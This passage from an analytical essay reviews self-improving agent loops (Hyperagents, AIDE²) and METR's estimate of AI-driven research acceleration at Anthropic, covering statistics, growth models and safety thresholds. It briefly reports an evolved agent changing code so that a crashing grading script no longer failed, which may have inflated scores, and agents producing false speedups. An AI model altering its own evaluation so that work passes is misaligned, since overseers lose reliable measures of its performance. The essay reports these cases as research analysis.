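Subtracting the parent's score removes the advantage of simply starting high. It also penalizes strong agents, which have less room to improve.

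Choosing better parents doesn't ensure that the gains will carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues ran the Huxley-Gödel Machine for comparison with their later system, the Mendel Gödel Machine. They report that the harness evolved by the Huxley-Gödel Machine lost 3.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks that the search had not used. The Mendel system's harness gained 10.0 points there, compared with more than 42 on the 60 tasks used to evolve it.

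### Hyperagents

*Hyperagents*, first released in March 2026, makes the diagnosis step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent that does the work and a meta agent that modifies the program, including the meta agent itself. The first meta agent gets almost no guidance. It is prompted to modify any part of the code and has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. It can also see the results of earlier agents and how many rounds remain.

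The evaluator, the tasks, the language model, the number of rounds and the rule for picking parents stay fixed in the main experiments. Zhang and colleagues ran every method five times, for 80 rounds on programming and 100 on a combination of two other tasks. One was predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was writing reward functions, the formulas that tell a simulated robot in training how well it is doing. These are the median scores on held-out tasks:

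| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Meta agent can change | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Meta agent frozen | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Meta agent can change, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, instructions rewritten by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

On programming, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, improving from 8.4 to 26.7 percent on the full Polyglot benchmark. Outside programming, they did at least as well as a version with a human-customized diagnosis step, though the difference was not statistically significant.

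The zeros exaggerate the contrast. The first agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the improvement to 0.710 came from fixing the format. The other comparisons are only marginally significant. With five runs per method, an exact two-sided version of the test that Zhang and colleagues used cannot give a *p*-value below 0.0625, so their reported values below 0.05 must come from a one-sided or approximate version.

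#### Improvement@k

To measure the meta agent separately, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k. A meta agent *M*, which stays frozen, gets *k* rounds to improve a task agent *A*. The measure is

imp@k = (test score of the best agent produced) − (test score of *A*),

where validation tasks determine which agent counts as best. Computing imp@k for an early and a late meta agent from the same *A* gives a swap test.

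They did this in a new field, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The later meta agents came from the runs on paper review and robot rewards and had never worked on grading. An experiment in the version of the paper dated 3 November 2026 moves the two parts of the program separately. This matters because Chen and colleagues, whose census closed in October, had not counted the original experiment as a swap test on the grounds that it moved both parts together. Each condition had five runs of 50 rounds:

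| What came from the earlier runs | imp@50 in each run | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

When all runs started from the first task agent, every run with a later meta agent (0.55 or higher) beat every run with the first meta agent (0.13 or lower). If the later meta agents were no better than the first, so complete a separation would happen by chance once in 252 times. This is the strongest evidence in any of these systems that a loop produced a better improver. By contrast, agents from the customized Darwin Gödel Machine had an imp@50 of zero in the same field, no better than its first agent.

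The evolved meta agents had added features that make the result plausible. They logged each generation's scores, kept notes on which changes had worked, and checked for lopsided predictions. In one run, the check flagged an agent that was accepting 99 percent of papers and was right 49 percent of the time. The agent's accuracy then rose to 63 percent.

The size of the advantage is harder to interpret. The first task agent again scored zero because of its output format, and the first meta agent mostly failed to fix this in 50 rounds. The later meta agents may have gained much of their lead by fixing the format. Grading proofs also resembles reviewing papers, since both require the agent to reproduce human verdicts, so a check for lopsided predictions would help with either. The runs were also matched in rounds but not in computation, since a later meta agent could make more calls to the language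 model in each round, up to a time limit.

A longer experiment suggests that the better improver saved time but did not raise the highest score the agents could reach. Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents keep changing for 200 rounds on the grading task. Those that began with evolved agents reached 0.640, and those that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The initially poor improver evidently got good enough during the run to nearly catch up. If both versions level off at about the same score, something other than the improver is probably limiting them.

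Letting the loop change more of itself did not automatically help either. In a separate experiment, hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for picking parents, starting from random choice. In every run they wrote variants of a standard method that favors high scorers but gives extra weight to agents tried less often. The average of the two test scores was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the rule people wrote. None of these differences was significant.

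### AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which uses two nested loops to improve an agent that does machine learning research. In the inner loop, the research agent edits a piece of code to improve its score until the agent has spent a fixed number of dollars. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code. The outer loop tests each new version on a set of research tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and harness design, and keeps it if its average score on hidden data beats the best so far.

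The outer agent could change how the research agent searched, what it remembered and which solution it submitted. The tasks, the budgets and the rule for accepting a rewrite were fixed. So were the language models, Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer loop and Gemini 3 Flash in the inner loop. The outer agent also stayed the same throughout the main run. It was AIDE-human, a commercial research agent that people at Weco had developed over two years.

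The main run lasted eight days and tried 99 rewrites. The outer loop accepted seven, the last of them at step 85, and the hidden score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. AIDE-human scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two more complete runs accepted two and four rewrites. These counts are weak evidence, because a loop that tried 99 useless changes would accept about four on average and would accept seven or more about one time in nine.

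The held-out results are much better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues tested agents from the main run on four benchmarks that had played no part in selection, with the same limits for every agent:

| Benchmark | Original agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | AIDE-human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (algorithm contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
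| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The loop clearly built a better research agent. Scores improved on all four benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. The final agent's lead over human work is less clear. It and AIDE-human scored within the margin of error of each other on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, and on ALE-Bench AIDE-human did no better than the loop's stripped-down starting agent. The gains also slowed, with only the ALE-Bench score clearly rising between steps 47 and 85.

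A human engineer might have made many of the changes. The original agent always built on its best solution and put its whole history into every prompt. The final agent alternates among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best solution so far. It also replaces the history with a short summary, which by the end of a run cut prompts to between a seventh and a fiftieth of their former length. Since the budget was in dollars, shorter prompts allowed more attempts.

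#### False gains

Some of the agents' apparent successes were still false. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up small programs for graphics processors, a kind of task the loop had not used, and then put the programs into real training code to see whether the speedup survived. They counted a result as false if the program was more than 2 percent faster on its own but either crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup. Among 38 cases, the share of false results fell from 55 percent for the original agent to 32 percent for the final one, compared with 39 percent for AIDE-human. The drop is an encouraging side effect, since the loop had not selected for it, but the final agent's lead over AIDE-human amounts to about three cases.

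The hidden scores in the outer loop were useful too. About a quarter of the working rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current best on the scores visible to the research agent, so a loop without hidden data might have accepted them.

On one task, the grading script crashed if any test case failed. The final agent's code includes an accepted change that prevents this crash. Repairing a faulty test is better than exploiting it, but some of the rise in the hidden score may have come from the repair rather than from better research. The held-out benchmarks do not have this problem.

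#### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues call AIDE² recursive self-improvement at the level of the harness, because each accepted rewrite becomes the code that the next round edits. This is a weaker form of recursion than an improver improving itself. Han and colleagues propose a four-level scale. Level 0 is a change that lasts only for the current task, and level 1 is a lasting gain in ability. At level 2, the system revises part of its own improvement process and keeps using the revision. Level 3 requires evidence that the revised process produces larger gains from the same starting point. The main AIDE² run fits level 1 because its improver was AIDE-human throughout.

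To see whether the loop could go further, Srikanth and colleagues ran an "ignition test". They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop and compared it with AIDE-human in the same role. Each improved the same starting agent for 50 steps, in three separate runs. The final scores averaged 0.780 with the discovered agent and 0.782 with AIDE-human. The discovered agent got near its final score after about 20 steps and AIDE-human after about 40, but the researchers consider the test inconclusive about which is the better improver.

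Three runs of each are too few to detect a modest difference. If final scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across runs, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of 1.6 points. Detecting a 1-point advantage at two standard errors would take 32 runs of each.

The choice of starting agent may also have hidden a difference. Both averages were close to 0.778, where the main run had ended, so there may have been little room left to improve on the selection tasks. A weaker starting agent would leave more room. The final scores also came from the selection tasks, not from an audit. Because the comparison was with AIDE-human, it could not show whether the loop's later agents were better at making improvements than its earlier ones. Testing that would require comparing the agent from step 47 with the loop's original agent.

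### What growing improver gains would look like

One successful swap test shows that an improver got better once. To show that its gains are growing, researchers would have to save the improver at several points in a run and give each version the same starting system and budget. The results might follow any of these invented patterns, in points gained:

| Improver saved after | Levels off | Steady improvement | Growing improvement |
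|---|---|---|---|
| 0 rounds | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 rounds | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 20 rounds | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| 30 rounds | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

In the last column, successive versions add 0.5, 1 and 2 points, so each block of ten rounds helps the improver more than the one before. The first column looks best after ten rounds, about when many studies stop.

A few studies have tested improvers from more than two rounds. Besides STOP, Chen and colleagues list one that ran meta agents from rounds 0 to 4 on the same initial task agent, and another that applied generators from three successive rounds to the same model. Later improvers did better in both, but neither study stated that the budgets were equal. MASS, the system in which one model plays every role, provides one of the few swap tests with matched budgets. Its updated model was a better optimizer than the original, but the gains were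 in scores from model judges. Scores on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat.

Nobody has yet shown growing gains in the improver. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement, and that progress in their experiments levels off within a few hundred rounds. They suggest the fixed tasks and evaluator may be the cause. If so, a swap test on those tasks might miss further gains in the improver, and researchers would need harder tasks to see them.

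Such an experiment would be feasible for systems like theirs. By their figures, 50 rounds on the grading task use about 22 million tokens. Testing the improvers from five points in a run, five times each, would use about 550 million tokens, or somewhat more if later versions use more computation per round.

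## Acceleration of AI research inside laboratories

Most of the loops described so far keep an important part fixed, usually the language model, the tasks or the evaluator. A company that develops language models changes all three. Its current models write code, run experiments and prepare data for their successors, so the company works as a self-improvement loop with roughly one round per generation of models. This loop is much less self-contained, because people, new data and more computing power keep entering it.

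The companies report that models already do a lot of this work. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50 percent for new code at Google and notes that OpenAI's chief executive expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. But these figures don't measure how much faster the next model arrives.

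Several of the earlier tests don't work on a whole company, because a company always takes in outside data and nobody can rerun its year from the same start. In principle, a swap test could give two similar teams the same starting model and computing budget, but give one team last year's AI assistant and the other this year's. In practice, even simpler experiments have become difficult. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, reports that METR could not run a randomized trial of AI assistance because developers so strongly preferred to work with AI. Researchers can still measure whether a company's models are improving faster than they used to, and estimate how much of any speedup AI caused.

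### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed attempt to measure this acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models.

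The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of method notes, describes an internal index covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them Anthropic's own. To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits two connected straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A single model can affect the fit considerably. Anthropic estimated that scores rose by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, or about five months of progress at the old rate, while Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 above it.

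METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment for Anthropic | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

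The 95 percent interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed moves the estimate anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Lewis pointed out the same weakness in the Epoch index, where the distances between models depend on an assumed curve. The benchmark scores alone are therefore compatible with very little acceleration.

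METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025.

The unreleased models strengthen the case that the change is lasting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate could explain the public models alone. Including the newer internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend.

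Still, a doubling of speed doesn't have to come from AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models arrived and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. People made this advance in method. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the new acceleration would come on top of the earlier one.

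#### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025 and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

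Readers can't check the guess, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need this information to work out whether the acceleration can continue. Even that might not be enough, since METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

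### The August risk report

METR's access also let it compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but also called exceeding two "plausible". METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

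The factor of two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra reports that Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Based on METR's assessment, she thinks the company has already crossed it.

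METR had been more critical of the previous risk report, from February, writing in its review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The August report was at least close to METR's own estimate, but readers of the public version could not tell how close.

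### Tests that no longer separate the models

In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view of public models, concluding that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Acceleration is hard to measure partly because models are saturating the tests. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less conviction than before because models had saturated its best task-based tests. METR also says that the benchmarks behind AECI are increasingly saturated. As scores approach a test's maximum, estimates of speed depend more on the assumed shape of the curve.

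New tests need to be harder, and someone has to measure their difficulty. Before METR can use a two-week task in its time horizon, for example, a skilled person has to spend two weeks on it, or someone has to estimate how long it would take. Errors in those estimates cause errors in the trend.

The tests also cover a part of the work that favors AI. Epoch AI warns that its evidence of the 2024 acceleration comes mainly from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much. METR's conclusion is likewise about well-specified tasks, which do not include deciding which experiment to run next.

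### When better AI makes research speed up

Economists often describe research with an equation of the form

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) *R*^*λ*,

where *A* is the level of technology, in this case the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, and *R* is research effort. The exponent *λ* measures how much additional effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as *A* rises.

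Suppose AI does all the research. Better algorithms then provide more or better researchers on the same chips, so let *R* grow in step with *A*. Substituting *A* for *R* and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = *A*^(*λ*−*β*).

Growth speeds up only if *λ* is greater than *β*. Every doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*λ*−*β*). If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take this long:

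| Doubling | *λ* − *β* = −0.3 | *λ* = *β* | *λ* − *β* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 14.8 | 12 | 9.7 |
| Third | 18.2 | 12 | 7.9 |
| Fourth | 22.4 | 12 | 6.4 |
| Fifth | 27.6 | 12 | 5.2 |

A loop can fail this condition without reaching a plateau, because *A* also keeps growing in the first column, though more and more slowly. A plateau requires a limit that the equation leaves out, such as a best possible algorithm. Growth in the last column must also reach some limit, because the equation predicts infinitely many doublings within about 64 months.

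Researchers can estimate *λ*/*β* from historical data. When effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows *λ*/*β* times as fast. For example, if effort doubled every 12 months and algorithmic efficiency every 10, the ratio would be 1.2. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a middle value of 1.2. That range includes both outcomes and depends heavily on judgment.

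#### The need for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed that software progress is roughly proportional to

(labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If effort combines the two inputs in this way and only labor grows with *A*, the condition becomes 0.55*λ* > *β*, so *λ*/*β* has to exceed 1.8 instead of 1. Kwa estimates that research compute is also growing threefold a year, which raises total research effort by a factor of 3^0.45, or about 1.6, even without better algorithms. That could keep progress fast for years, but the loop would depend on a supply of chips.

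The formula assumes that labor can partly replace compute. If every useful experiment needs a fixed amount of compute, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort, and more AI researchers add nothing once they reach that limit. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated that labor and compute replace each other easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in a version that accounts for the growing size of experiments near the frontier.

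The equation also overstates AI's present role. *R* does not yet grow in step with *A* because people still do part of the work, and their number is growing at about the same rate as before. METR reports that AI can't yet do major work on its own in the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

#### A lasting gain from partial automation

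A one-time increase in research speed would not keep progress at a higher rate, because the laboratory would reach the harder problems sooner. Suppose effort had been growing by 65 percent a year, *λ* is 1, and AI then makes researchers permanently more productive by an amount that doubles the rate of progress. If their productivity rises no further, progress falls to 1.4 times the old rate after one year and 1.2 times after two. (These figures hold for any value of *β*.)

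Cotra draws the same conclusion about Anthropic. Progress could have stayed at double speed for months only if the help from AI kept growing or some other input grew faster than before. If METR's estimate is right, continued growth in AI's help is better evidence of a working feedback loop than the doubling itself. It doesn't show that *λ* exceeds *β*, because a growing stock of research chips could have made up for any shortfall.

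### From more code to faster progress

One can also use data on researchers' work to calculate how much faster progress should be. Kwa began with Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI helps only with coding, and research output is proportional to code^0.5 × other work^0.5, then output per researcher rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The result barely changes if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. It changes more if AI mainly speeds up code that matters little. Kwa's central estimate is a factor of about 2.5.

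The line count is the weak point in Kwa's estimate. In a METR trial from early 2025, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks when they could use AI as when they could not. Correcting for a factor of 1.8 would lower the estimate to about 2. People also write code they would never have bothered with before, such as a web page that shows a project's dependencies.

With Greenblatt's weights, a 2.8-fold gain in labor speeds up algorithmic progress by 2.8^0.55, or 1.8 times. Better models come from both algorithms and training compute. The overall speed-up is 1.4 times if algorithms supplied half of the earlier progress, and 1.6 times if they supplied 80 percent. Both figures are within METR's range but below its best guess of two. But the code data are about half a year older, and the calculation leaves out any help with work other than coding.

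Cotra works backward from a doubling of total progress to the gain in labor it would require. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress must rise by a factor of 1 + 1/*s*, where *s* is the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. This factor is 3 if the share was half and 2.5 if it was two-thirds. Cotra gives labor and compute equal weight, so she squares the factor to get the necessary gain in labor. She allows for uncertainty with a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises the estimate to about 10 because improvements have become harder to find.

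That matches an informal poll in which Anthropic's staff said their best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but the poll is weak evidence. Staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR gave the answers little weight. People can also badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In the same METR trial that measured line counts, programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

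Cotra's result depends heavily on *s*, the share of earlier progress that came from algorithms. If that share was 80 percent, algorithms would need to advance only 2.25 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. By Cotra's method, labor would have to increase about fivefold, before any allowance for harder problems. A large *s* therefore makes it easier to explain the doubling with the modest gains that Kwa calculates.

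### Recursion, automation or computing power

Cotra and Mowshowitz both think that recursive self-improvement may be close. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz argues that METR's findings put progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid AI development, and that there are no clear bottlenecks. The results support their view in that they exceeded earlier forecasts. Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But Cotra and Mowshowitz's extrapolation depends on *λ* staying above *β* with the compute available, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that would help readers judge whether it will.

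Much of this evidence also fits a less dramatic account, in which people direct the research and AI carries out more of the work. In April, Anthropic said the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Choosing among those ideas could then become the limit. In *TASTE*, the best model picked the better research proposal 60 percent of the time, which suggests that models can't yet take over this choice. If they don't get better at it, automation will speed up research only until people can't evaluate the results any faster, which would be a relocated failure on the scale of a company.

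Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes more of the acceleration to compute. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, the computing power used to build a model, but Tadepalli is concerned with the compute used for experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy them more of this compute, because extra ideas are useless if nobody can test them. If labor and research compute rise by the same factor, labor accounts for 55 percent of the gain under Greenblatt's weights, and 55 percent of METR's 80 percent is 44 percent. Tadepalli likewise concludes that AI's direct share is below half.

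This argument depends on what the company actually bought, and he infers the increase in compute from Anthropic's incentives. Dividing the credit is also partly a matter of definition, because in his account the company buys the extra compute in response to what AI can do. The division still matters for predicting a plateau, because software can spread through a company in days, whereas chips require money, electricity and factories. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes how sales of the models can pay for more compute. He finds that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. A loop that depends on customers may continue for a long time, but a weak market can stall it, as can a lack of ideas.

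Better records could distinguish between these explanations. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how many researchers they employ, how those researchers spend their time, how they divide their compute, and what share of research spending goes to capital rather than staff. They suggest that companies report some of these figures to governments confidentially, since companies regard them as commercially sensitive. Midway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities research.

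A chip shortage would provide a natural experiment. If a laboratory's research compute stopped growing for a year while its models continued to improve at an increasing rate, with no unusual hiring, that would be evidence against Tadepalli's explanation. If progress fell back toward its old rate, that would show the loop had depended on a growing supply of chips.
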